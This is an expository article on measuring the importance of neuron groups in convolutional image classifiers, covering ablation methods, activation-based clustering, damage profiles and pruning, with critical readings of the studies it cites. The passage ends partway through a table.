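# The importance of neuron groups in convolutional networks, and what activation, selectivity and ablation say about it

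## Units, ablation and what "important" can mean

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes. It passes each image through a stack of layers, and every layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before it. Each of these numbers is a neuron, and its value for a given image is its activation. The constants in the computation are called weights. Training adjusts them automatically in small steps until the network classifies most of a large set of labelled images correctly. Nobody assigns a task to any single neuron, so researchers have to find out what a neuron contributes after training.

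They do so with two methods from neuroscience. In recording, they present many images and note which neurons respond to which. In lesioning, they disable some neurons and measure what the network can no longer do. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, whereas an experimenter can read every activation in an artificial network and disable any neuron exactly. Neuroscientists give lesions more weight than recordings as evidence of function. According to Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, their gold standard is a pair of lesions in which each impairs the function that the other spares, and a neuron's response preference is only a proxy for this.

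In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) grouped the neurons of small image classifiers by the stimuli they respond to together and by the damage that follows their removal. They concluded that no one measure, whether a neuron's activation strength, its preference for one class or the effect of removing it, is enough on its own to show how much the neuron matters to the task. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as one neuron, how an experimenter "removes" it, and what "matters" means.

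### From an image to feature maps

A grey digital image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A convolutional layer processes it with filters, also known as kernels. A filter is a small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5, together with one extra constant called the bias. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the 25 products and the bias. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum, until it has covered the whole image. For the position in row *i* and column *j*, with pixels *x*, weights *w* and bias *b*, the sum is

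z(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v),

where *u* and *v* run over the rows and columns of the filter. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half, for instance, gives large sums along vertical edges where bright turns to dark.

The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a = max(0, z), which replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a step like this, stacked layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. After ReLU, no activation is negative, and a neuron usually outputs exactly zero when its pattern is absent from the image.

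The grid of activations from one filter is called a feature map. A layer has many filters, so it produces many maps. Each filter in the next layer covers a small window across all of them. Most networks also shrink the maps between layers. Meyes and colleagues used pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 square.

Meyes and colleagues' network has three convolutional layers with 64 filters each, two fully connected layers of 512 neurons each, and ten outputs, one per class. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every number in the layer before. The images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so the maps measure 14 by 14, 7 by 7 and 3 by 3 after pooling. Without the outputs, that makes 64 × (196 + 49 + 9) + 1,024 = 17,280 neurons, the total they report.

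A convolutional network has far fewer units to ablate than it has neurons. All the neurons in a feature map share the same weights and detect the same pattern at different positions, so zeroing a filter silences the entire map. For this reason, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, count a whole feature map as one unit, like a single neuron in a fully connected layer. To get one activation for a map, they average over its positions. Counted this way, the network of Meyes and colleagues has 192 + 1,024 = 1,216 units.

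Removing one filter therefore removes 196, 49 or 9 neurons, depending on the layer. Meyes and colleagues give the number as 25 in every layer, which is the size of the filter's window, not its feature map. This error does not change what the ablation does to the network, but it matters to anyone who judges a group's size from a plot of neurons, where a first-layer filter fills 196 places and a fully connected neuron fills one.

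### Ways of removing a unit

Ablation means removing a unit's influence from a trained network. The experimenter compares the altered network's accuracy on the test images with the intact network's, and the difference in percentage points is the damage. The idea is old. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) cites 1988 work by Sietsma and Dow both for checking units for redundancy and for pruning, which means deleting units or connections to make a network smaller.

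Ablation replaces a unit's output with a number the experimenter chooses. It doesn't strictly remove the unit, because the next layer still requires an input in its place.

Meyes and colleagues set the unit's incoming weights and bias to zero, as do Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Morcos and colleagues instead clamp the activation to zero. The two methods give the same result in a plain network, because zero weights and zero bias produce a sum of zero, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results can differ when there is batch normalisation between the filter and ReLU, because it rescales each map with averages stored during training and can turn a map of zeros into a map of some other constant.

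The main alternative to zero ablation is mean ablation, which fixes a unit's activation at its mean over many images. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses it in convolutional networks because a constant activation stops the flow of information through the filter, and using the mean rather than zero preserves the average signal that later layers receive. A unit's activation for image *x* is a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the mean and δ(x) is the deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only δ(x), so they measure importance in different senses, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for components of language models.

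Morcos and colleagues found that clamping feature maps to their means did significantly more damage than clamping them to zero, the opposite of what this reasoning would lead us to expect. In an appendix, they took convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tracked accuracy as they ablated more and more feature maps. They calculated the means separately for each position in the map, and used zero in all their other experiments.

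They offer no explanation beyond a general warning that setting a unit to a value it hardly ever takes is likely to do drastic harm. A possible explanation is the effect of ReLU. A unit that is silent on most images and responds strongly to a few has a small positive mean, which it may almost never output. Clamping the unit to that mean makes it respond faintly to every image, and these faint responses add up when dozens of units are ablated. Zero is the value such a unit has most of the time. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes a replacement along these lines, the neuron's most common activation, which would be zero for a mostly silent ReLU unit.

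The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation can change which units look important, as well as how much damage ablating them does. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two in seven language models. In the five whose mean activations are close to zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. A ReLU unit that ever activates has a positive mean, so feature maps are more likely to resemble the GPT-2 case.

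Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the clearest account of what goes wrong. A replacement value can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the component carried about the image or text at hand, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

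a* = the value of *a* that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs *a*,

where the loss measures how far the altered network's outputs stray from those of the intact one. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, even a random one, because its average loss is a weighted average of the losses from constants and none of those is below the minimum. Any damage beyond the minimum is therefore spoofing.

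Spoofing can account for most of the damage measured by ablation. In GPT-2-small, on sentences that the model had to complete with the right name, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. These components are attention heads and other parts of a language model, so the percentages are weak evidence about feature maps, but the distinction between deletion and spoofing applies to any network.

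Evidence from image recognition supports the same conclusion, though again not for single feature maps. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested networks on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the output of whole blocks (large components with many channels) with its mean. They then compared the damage with that from a change of exactly the same size in the same place, but with the channels shuffled so that the change no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block did 0.34 points of damage on average, and the shuffled change did practically the same. Averaged over the blocks, the difference lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, an older network with a different design, the real ablation was worse than the shuffled one by up to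 4.2 points. The comparison can therefore detect a loss of content where there is one, and damage after an ablation is not by itself proof that the component's content mattered.

Kousar and Zia also tried resampling, which replaces the block's output with its output for another, randomly drawn image. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this as probably the most principled option, since every replacement is an activation that really occurs. In Kousar and Zia's tests, resampling did significantly more damage than replacing the output with the mean in seven of the twelve blocks, and significantly less in none. They attribute this to the size of the change, since two random samples differ from each other by about √2 times as much as one sample differs from the mean.

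So no replacement value is neutral. Damage figures can be compared only between experiments that use the same replacement, and a small difference between two units may come from the ablation method.

### Five senses of "important"

Meyes and colleagues use the change in accuracy after ablation as their measure of a unit's importance for representing a class. They then conclude that the same quantity is not a sufficient sign of importance for the overall task. Both statements can be true only if the word has more than one sense. In the literature on ablation it has at least five. A unit or a group of units may be important because:

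- the network loses overall accuracy without it;
- the network loses accuracy on a particular class without it;
- the loss remains after further training of what is left;
- the group can do the task, or part of it, with everything else disabled; or
- the network could not have learned the task without it.

Removing a unit can do great damage to one class but little damage overall. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the overall damage is the average of the class damages. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes. If removing a unit makes the network fail on every image of one class and changes nothing else, the network loses at most 50 images out of 50,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If it recognised only 80% of that class before the removal, the loss is 0.08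 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues found almost this case in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 200 test images per class, those two drops amount to 76 fewer correct answers out of 73,000, or 0.10 of a point, which is about half of the overall fall. Gains in some classes can also cancel losses in others. When a network has few classes, each one makes up a larger share of overall accuracy. In the ten-class networks of Meyes and colleagues, losing one class entirely can lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, so damage to a single class is much easier to see in the overall figure than it is on ImageNet.

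Measuring the damage that remains after retraining is a stricter test of importance, because retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for what was removed. Most ablation studies don't do this. Ghorbani and Zou keep all weights fixed because even brief retraining for every set of filters they test would take too much computing time. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) do retrain, and they treat the accuracy that isn't recovered as a measure of irreplaceability. They warn that this measure is not interchangeable with their others, such as the immediate loss when they disturb the weights. However, their "neurons" are single weights, and removing one connection is a much smaller change than removing a feature map.

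A test of sufficiency reverses the experiment by keeping the group and disabling all other units. In the notation of Ghorbani and Zou, V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in the set S still work, and N is the set of all units. The damage from removing unit *i* is V(N) − V(N without i), while the sufficiency of a group S is V(S). Neither quantity determines the other. If two units are redundant, removing either one alone does no damage, though a group that contains just one of them may do the whole task. Conversely, the network fails without the filters of its first layer, but those filters achieve nothing if every later layer is disabled. The test makes sense for groups rather than single units, which hardly ever pass it because performance falls to almost nothing once S is small enough.

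Keeping a group of units and replacing the rest of the network is more sensitive to the replacement value than removing the group, because it replaces nearly everything. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports such a test for small sets of components in a language model. When the rest of the model was set to zero, 33% of predictions were preserved, compared with 5% when it was set to its mean and 3% when it was resampled. When the selected components were removed instead, the results for the three replacements differed by at most seven percentage points.

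Ablating a unit in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed that unit to learn. The unit may have helped early in training and have no effect by the end. Or the trained network may depend heavily on the unit, but might have learned just as well without it because other units would have filled its role. Retraining after the ablation does not answer the question either, because the remaining weights were first learned with the unit present. Morcos and colleagues come close to this sense of importance when they suggest, partly from ablation results, that units with high class selectivity (a strong preference for one class over the others) may harm a network's performance. Testing that requires suppressing selectivity during training and measuring the network's performance at the end.

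## Groups of neurons that respond together

One way to group neurons is by the images that activate them. An experimenter shows a trained network a set of images and records every activation in a table called the activation matrix, with one row per image and one column per neuron. A response group is a set of neurons with similar columns, so their activations rise and fall on the same images.

The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation. If a(i, j) is the activation of neuron *j* on image *i*, and m(j) is that neuron's mean over all the images, the correlation between neurons *j* and *k* is

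r(j, k) = Σ [a(i, j) − m(j)] · [a(i, k) − m(k)] / √( Σ [a(i, j) − m(j)]² · Σ [a(i, k) − m(k)]² ),

where each sum runs over the images. The result is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. The size of a neuron's responses makes no difference, because the formula subtracts the means and divides by the spread.

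Other measures do depend on the size of the outputs, and they can produce different groups from the same matrix. Suppose that on three images neuron A outputs 0, 1 and 2, neuron B outputs 0, 10 and 20, and neuron C outputs 2, 1 and 0. The correlation of A with B is 1 and with C is −1, so correlation groups A with B. But if we treat each column as a point and measure straight-line distance, A is about 20 from B and 2.8 from C, so this measure groups A with C.

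### A map with one point per neuron

Meyes and colleagues trained three copies of their network, each on a different set of small greyscale images in ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Kuzushiji-MNIST contains cursive Japanese characters, and Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing. The networks classified 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2% of the test images correctly. For each network, Meyes and colleagues recorded the activation of all 17,280 neurons on 9,984 test images, giving a matrix of about 172 million numbers.

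Each column of this matrix is a point in a space with 9,984 dimensions, one per image. To plot these points in two dimensions, they used UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, with stronger links for closer neighbours. It then places all the points on a flat map and gradually moves them, pulling linked points together and pushing the others apart, until the map reflects the links as well as it can. Neurons with similar columns therefore tend to end up side by side. The size of a cluster and the distance between two clusters mean much less, because UMAP measures closeness relative to each point's surroundings.

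Meyes and colleagues then coloured each neuron on the map by its activation. In the Fashion-MNIST network, a picture of trousers and a picture of a pullover activated different clusters. They found distinct clusters for all ten classes and some regions that several classes shared. They concluded that different sets of neurons represent different classes, and that even the early layers contain class-specific features. The second conclusion surprised them, since researchers usually expect early layers to detect general features such as edges. Classes that look alike did not reliably activate the same regions. Colouring the same map by class selectivity or by the effect of ablation gave different patterns again.

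### What the map can show

Most of the points on the map come from the first layer, whose feature maps have 64 × 196 = 12,544 positions, or 73% of the total. The second layer supplies 18%, the third 3% and the two fully connected layers together 6%.

The class-specific regions in early layers may show only where the garment lies in the image. Trousers fill a narrow upright strip, while a pullover fills a broad area with a sleeve on each side. A filter that responds to any patch of bright fabric will be active at different positions for the two garments, and each position is a separate point on the map. The two pictures would then activate different clusters even if no filter in the layer were specific to a class.

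Neighbouring positions in a feature map also respond alike simply because their inputs overlap. After pooling, a first-layer neuron depends on a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, and the neuron next to it depends on a patch two pixels further along, so they share 24 of their 36 pixels. Meyes and colleagues kept UMAP's standard settings, which link each point to 15 neighbours, and all 15 could come from the same first-layer filter. A tight cluster in the UMAP plot may therefore be a single unit, or part of one, rather than a group of units that respond together.

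By default, UMAP compares neurons by straight-line distance, which depends on the size of their responses as well as the pattern. Activations differ so much in size between layers that Meyes and colleagues rescaled them layer by layer before colouring the map, but they do not describe doing so before computing it. Two neurons in different layers that respond to the same images could therefore lie far apart on the map.

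They also identified the clusters by eye. For a second kind of map, with one point per image, they calculated the percentage of a point's six nearest neighbours that belong to its own class. They report no comparable figure for the map of neurons, so it is hard to say how distinct its clusters are or where one ends.

Finally, the activation colours come from a single example image per class, while the selectivity colours use averages over all the test images of each class, about a thousand. One image of trousers is weak evidence about how the network responds to trousers in general, and Meyes and colleagues note that images of the same class in Kuzushiji-MNIST differ greatly. They take the mismatch between the two colourings as a sign that the neurons most selective for a class are not necessarily the most active on it. That may be true, but some mismatch would appear anyway because the two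 colourings use such different numbers of images.

Later studies avoid several of these problems. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) reduces each feature map to one number per image before calculating correlations. In the network of Meyes and colleagues, this would cut the first layer's share of the columns from 73% to 5%. But the study uses the absolute value of the correlation, so two units count as closely connected even if one is active exactly when the other is silent.

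*FlowGenesis* (2026), which describes a method for adding and deleting neurons during training, groups neurons by a fixed procedure instead of by eye. It defines the distance between two neurons as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their responses, and repeatedly merges the clusters whose members are closest on average, ending with at most five. It then recalculates the correlations on a second set of examples. This check is useful because neurons that responded together only by coincidence on the first set should not do so on the second, but it cannot show that the groups matter to the task.

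### Whether neurons that respond together work together

A neuron's activation depends on the weights that lead into it and on the layers before it. Correlations between activations therefore don't show how each neuron affects the network's answer, because that effect depends on the weights that lead out of the neuron.

Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights, so that both always output the same value *a*. A neuron in the next layer with weights *v* and *w* on these outputs receives (v + w) · a from them. If *v* and *w* are both 0.5, each neuron supplies half of the total. If *v* is 1 and *w* is −1, their contributions cancel, and removing both neurons doesn't change that neuron's input. The correlation between the two neurons is 1 in both cases.

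In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped the neurons in a layer of simple fully connected networks by "upstream" similarity, such as whether their activations vary together across images, and by "downstream" similarity, such as whether small changes in their activations have similar effects on the output. Different upstream measures usually produced similar groups, as did different downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. Lange and colleagues did not test convolutional networks, though neurons in those networks also have separate incoming and outgoing weights.

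Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, lists three ways a response group can arise. The members may carry out a function together, they may share a source of input but add little to the output, or they may all add a similar signal that the rest of the network has to compensate for. In the last case, removing them could even help. The correlations look the same in all three cases, so Xu proposes removing the group and comparing the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size.

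Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) had already made this comparison in image networks in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. One of these networks classified MNIST digits and was close in design to Meyes and colleagues' network. Hod and colleagues clustered the feature maps by the squared correlation between their activations and split each cluster by layer. They then removed each resulting group and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

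An unusually large number of the groups did more damage when removed than most of their random counterparts, though the typical group often did not. In VGG-16, a large ImageNet network, removing a response group did roughly 13% to 26% more damage on average than removing a random one, depending on how Hod and colleagues formed the groups. In ResNet18, also on ImageNet, and in a CIFAR-10 network, the average response group did no more damage than a random one. The small MNIST network showed no clear difference. Correlated activity can therefore help researchers find some important groups, but it poorly predicts whether a given group is important.

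The results also count against the idea that each response group serves a particular class. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the class that lost the most accuracy when a group was removed and the class that lost the least. In every network they tested this way, the average gap was smaller for response groups than for random groups. The neurons in a response group seem instead to have shared a sensitivity to visual features, since in the VGG networks a single artificial image could excite a whole response group more strongly than a random group. Hod and colleagues also formed groups from the weights alone, without showing the network any images. These groups did about as well in the removal tests, so recording activations brought no clear advantage.

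Xu's tests concern attention heads, components of language models that control which earlier words the model draws on. In two conventional models, groups of heads with correlated activity passed all four removal tests. In a third model, which sends each input through only some of its parts, removing the group improved the model's predictions. The successes call for some caution because Xu used existing labels of what the heads do to choose which group to test. Also, in the test with the most sharply separated group, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time even before the removal, so it had little performance to lose. Still, the failure in the third model shows that a statistically reliable response group can be useless or even harmful to the task.

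The most favourable evidence comes from a spiking network, whose neurons emit all-or-nothing pulses. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studies one that sorts photographs into 100 classes. For each neuron, it identifies the group of neurons in the previous layer whose pulses correlate with that neuron's more than chance would explain. The neuron is unlikely to fire until enough of this group fires at once, and beyond that point its probability of firing climbs steadily. Reliable information about the class appears only in the rare moments when much of the group fires together.

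These groups predict the activity of a target neuron in the next layer, which a group of neurons that merely respond together need not do. But some correlation is expected, because the target neuron gets its input from the previous layer. The members also only have to correlate with the target, not with each other. The study removes no groups and leaves causal tests to future work.

### Training a network to form groups

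If incoming and outgoing weights can disagree about which neurons belong together, training could push them to agree. This is the idea of Gao, Ascoli and Zhao (2019), in *BEAN*. They took it from the neuroscience of cell assemblies, groups of strongly connected brain cells that fire together. During training they add a penalty to the error that the network has to minimise:

P = (1 / SN²) · Σ C(j, k) · [a(i, j) − a(i, k)]².

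Here *S* is the number of images, *N* is the number of neurons in the layer, and the sum runs over every image *i* and every pair of neurons *j* and *k*. C(j, k) is large when both neurons have strong weights to the same neurons in the next layer, so the penalty is high when two such neurons respond to different images. Training can reduce the penalty by making the two neurons respond alike or by weakening their shared connections. A stricter version, BEAN-2, replaces C(j, k) with its square, so that a few strong overlaps count for more than many weak ones.

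The penalty produced clear groups in fully connected layers. Gao and colleagues sorted the neurons of the last fully connected layer into ten clusters by their outgoing weights. They rated the clustering by its silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each neuron is much closer to its own cluster than to the next nearest. The score was about 0.9 with the penalty and about 0.5 without it. When LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, was trained on MNIST with BEAN-2, images of a given digit activated only one group.

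Gao and colleagues then assigned each neuron in LeNet-5's last fully connected layer to the digit that activated it most on average, removed the neurons for one digit at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy for every digit. With the penalty, and especially with BEAN-2, they saw a clear association between the neurons' selectivity and the loss of accuracy, which they did not see in the ordinary network.

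This is the closest match between a response group and a working group in any of these studies, but the conditions favoured it. The last fully connected layer feeds straight into the ten outputs, so neurons there with similar outgoing weights support the same digits almost by definition, and the penalty also makes them respond alike. Gao and colleagues present the removal results only as a chart, without the comparison to random groups that Hod and colleagues made. They say the effect on lower layers is not yet clear. Their result shows that neurons can respond together and work together when training rewards it, but the link did not appear in the ordinary network, where nothing rewarded it.

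### Pruning with functional connectivity

Neuroscientists use the term functional connectivity for correlations between the activity of different brain regions. In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) use this idea to decide which units to delete from an image classifier. They hypothesize that a network can lose most of its units and keep its accuracy if the pruning preserves its functional connectivity. If they are right, correlated activity would be a practical guide to which units are important.

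However, they measure functional connectivity only among the network's outputs, one per class. For each class, they separate the images the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. In each set, they calculate how similar the activations of each pair of outputs are, and condense these similarities into one number per output. They subtract the numbers for wrong answers from those for right answers, and extract the main patterns in these differences across all classes. A hidden unit's score depends on how closely its weights align with those patterns, after scaling by the average weights of the output layer. They remove the units with low scores and further train only the output layer.

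The score does not use the hidden units' activations, so the method does not look for groups of hidden units that respond together. The formula multiplies a unit's list of weights, entry by entry, with a pattern that has one entry per output. In the MNIST network, a first-layer neuron has 784 weights but there are ten outputs, and Illeperuma and colleagues do not explain how they match the two.

They compared their method, ASF-S, with three others, SLIMING, SNOWS and SVD pruning. Conv2Net and Conv6Net are small networks with two and six convolutional layers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after each method removed 70% of the network's parameters.

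| Network and images | ASF-S | SLIMING | SNOWS | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2Net, CIFAR-10 | 7.74 | 5.05 | 29.0 | 44.13 |
| Conv6Net, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 6.15 | 22.27 | 64.25 |
| Conv2Net, CIFAR-100 | 3.55 | 15.61 | 18.08 | 15.85 |
| Conv6Net, CIFAR-100 | 18.59 | 38.00 | 42.06 | 43.48 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.46 | 48.68 | 47.25 | 50.55 |

ASF-S did best in four of the five cases and lost no accuracy in one of them. It also lost none in a fully connected network for MNIST. The losses on CIFAR-100 were still large for the two deeper networks, and Illeperuma and colleagues did not test ImageNet or networks with skip connections, such as ResNet.

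Their comparison with simpler criteria is less informative, because the amounts of pruning differ. In Conv2Net, ASF-S lost 3.78 points after removing 75.8% of the parameters. Deleting the filters with the smallest total weight lost 12.99 points after removing 90%, and random deletion lost 10.64 points after removing 87%. In a test on BERT, a language model, Illeperuma and colleagues deleted 70% of the neurons in parts of three layers and retrained the output layer. Accuracy was 94.59% with ASF-S and 94.39% with random deletion, compared with 94.54% for the intact model. Because random deletion did almost no harm, this test provides little evidence about which neurons matter.

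The good results on image networks could come from the part of the score that uses the weights, or from the search over many pruning thresholds for each layer. One could test whether functional connectivity contributes anything by shuffling the pattern from the output layer, pruning again with the same threshold search, and seeing whether accuracy falls, but Illeperuma and colleagues do not report this control.

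## Groups of neurons whose removal does similar damage

Response groups depend on what makes neurons active. Researchers can also group units by what the network loses without them. To do this, they ablate one unit at a time and measure the accuracy on each class. If A(c) is the intact network's accuracy on class *c*, and A(c, i) is its accuracy on that class without unit *i*, the damage is

D(i, c) = A(c) − A(c, i).

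In a network with ten classes, this gives each unit a damage profile of ten numbers, where positive numbers are losses and negative numbers are gains. A damage group is a set of units with similar profiles.

Suppose removing one unit lowers accuracy on trousers by 20 points and doesn't affect the other nine classes, while removing another lowers accuracy on every class by 2 points. Both removals lower overall accuracy by 2 points, but the units belong in different damage groups.

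As with activations, different measures of similarity can produce different groups. If removing one unit does 0.2 points of damage and removing another does 20, in both cases only on trousers, their profiles have a correlation of 1. By straight-line distance, the first unit is much closer to units whose removal does no damage than to the second. Each profile also has only ten numbers, so strong correlations can easily arise by chance. If the profiles were pure noise, about 5% of pairs would have a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63. In the network of Meyes and colleagues, which has 1,216 units, that would be about 37,000 of roughly 739,000 pairs.

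### Damage profiles in a small network

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the damage from removing single neurons in a very small, fully connected network. The network has hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, and it classified 94.6% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The table shows the damage, in percentage points, for five of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer.

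| Neuron removed | Overall damage | Effect on individual digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 on 1, 4, 7 and 9; around 30 on 6 and 8; under 10 on the rest |
| 3 | 25.4 | A gain of 5.7 on 5 |
| 20 | 14.6 | Losses on some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | Much larger loss on 1 than on any other digit |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Removing neuron 11, 13 or 18 did about as little damage as removing neuron 6, so these four form a damage group. Their incoming weights hardly changed during training, which suggests that they never learned much. In other networks, a group like this could include both idle units and units with important but redundant roles, because both kinds have profiles close to zero. Even in this small network, removing two neurons together sometimes did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

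The gain on 5 after removing neuron 3 is not unusual. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports a similar finding by Zhou and colleagues, that removing units with class-specific features can improve the detection of an unrelated class. The network assigns each image to the class with the highest output, so removing a unit that supports the answer 3 may let the network correctly classify some 5s that it used to mistake for 3s.

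In 2019, Meyes and colleagues suggested that selective ablation might raise a network's accuracy above the level it reached in training. The gain on the digit 5 is poor evidence for this, because the same removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points. Accuracy on a class also counts only images of that class, so a network that answered 5 to every image would score 100% on the 5s. To tell a real improvement from a bias towards 5, an experimenter would also need to know how many other digits the network labels as 5, and a damage profile doesn't include this count.

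### Which images a removal affects

A damage profile gives one number per class, so two units can have the same profile even if removing them makes the network fail on different images. To see which images each removal affected, Meyes and colleagues mapped all 10,000 test digits with t-SNE, a method related to UMAP that also tries to keep neighbouring points together. They computed the map once, from the pixels, and for each removal coloured the digits that the network had classified correctly before it but misclassified after it.

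After removing neuron 12, most of these errors were in the upper part of the map and included several digits. The errors from removing neuron 20 were close together within each class, which suggests that the network had trouble with particular ways of writing a 1, 6 or 9. Both neurons affect the digit 1, but the maps show how an experimenter could compare them in more detail, using a profile with one entry for each of the 10,000 images instead of one for each of the ten digits.

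Meyes and colleagues took the maps as a sign that specific parts of the network represent specific features of the data, but at least some of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so two images with nearly the same pixels produce nearly the same activation. Removing the neuron therefore tends to affect both images or neither, so errors would bunch together to some extent for almost any neuron in this layer.

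t-SNE can also make clusters look more distinct than they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) contains a proof that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce exactly the same map as data with strongly separated ones. This does little harm to the error maps, because they concern which images are neighbours and not how far apart the clusters are. It is a stronger warning for anyone who uses a map to decide how many groups there are.

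### Sorting removals into groups

*Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) contains an early attempt to use a clustering algorithm to find groups of neurons whose removal does similar damage. Lillian and colleagues five times trained from scratch a convolutional network that steers a robot as it guides a metal loop along a bent wire. In each trained network, they divided the neurons of one layer near the output into ten groups and removed one group at a time.

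The network does not sort images into classes, so Lillian and colleagues measured its movements instead of its accuracy. They recorded the sideways movement and rotation that the damaged network produced for each of 24 images of wires. This gave each removal a profile of 48 numbers, and there were 50 profiles in total. They grouped the profiles with K-means, an algorithm that arranges points around a chosen number of centres. Six clusters fitted best. Every cluster contained removals from at least four of the five networks, and three contained removals from all five. They concluded that the network develops parts with the same functions each time it is trained.

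The evidence for six distinct functions is weak. The best silhouette score was 0.309, compared with about 0.9 for the groups that Gao and colleagues produced with their training penalty. Each removal shifted the robot's movement in the same direction whatever the image, so the 48 numbers mostly measure the same two things, how far the robot moved sideways and how far it turned. If every removal had pushed the output in a random direction, a cluster of eight profiles would still include at least four of the five networks about 90% of the time. The spread across networks therefore fits random shifts about as well as shared functions.

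The ten groups within each layer are also somewhat arbitrary, as Lillian and colleagues acknowledge. They expected neighbouring neurons to have related functions because convolution preserves the layout of the image, but they removed neurons from a fully connected layer, where the order of the neurons has no such meaning.

### Removing half a layer at random

Meyes and colleagues began their 2020 experiments by removing many units at once to measure how strongly each class depends on each layer. Removing smaller shares of a layer made little difference, so they report the results for removing half. For each layer, they removed a random half of the units 100 times and averaged the change in accuracy for every class.

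In the MNIST network, the digit 7 lost the most accuracy and 3 lost the least. The damage to 2 and 7 came mainly from removing neurons in the third convolutional layer, while the damage to 1, 8 and 9 was spread more evenly across all three. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network uses more of its capacity for 7 than for 3, or that it represents 3 more redundantly.

The reverse of the first explanation is just as plausible. A class that relies on many filters may cope better with losing half of them than a class that relies on a few. If so, a large drop in accuracy would be a sign of little capacity. Removing units at random can show that a class is fragile, but not how many units serve it.

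Ablation can harm some classes much more than others. In one ablation of a random half of the filters in the first layer of the Kuzushiji-MNIST network, one class lost 30.9 points and another lost 0.4. This was a single draw, so removing a different half might have produced a different ranking of the classes.

Meyes and colleagues also mapped the test images by their activations in each layer of this damaged network. Images of the same class stayed about as close together as before in every layer except the output, where most of the misclassified images came from the class that had lost 30.9 points. The class that had lost only 0.4 points had formed one cluster on the intact network's output map but was now in pieces, so a visible change on a map can come with very little loss of accuracy.

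Fragile classes are a problem when forming damage groups. If the network can barely tell one class from its neighbours, almost any removal will hurt that class most, and many units will have similar profiles without having a special role in recognising it. One correction would be to subtract each class's average loss over all removals from every profile. A stricter check is the pair of opposite lesions that Saha and colleagues discuss. If removing one group harms recognition of trousers but not pullovers, and removing another does the reverse, the fragility of one class cannot explain both results.

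### A score for specific damage

To describe the effect of a single removal, Meyes and colleagues reduce the damage profile to one number, the ablation effect selectivity (AES):

AES = (Δmax − Δelse) / (Δmax + Δelse).

Δmax is the highest change in accuracy for any class, and Δelse is the average change for the other classes. The formula is their class selectivity formula with changes in accuracy in place of mean activations. The table applies it to invented removals in a ten-class network. All changes are in percentage points, with losses as positive numbers.

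| Δmax | Δelse | Overall damage | AES |
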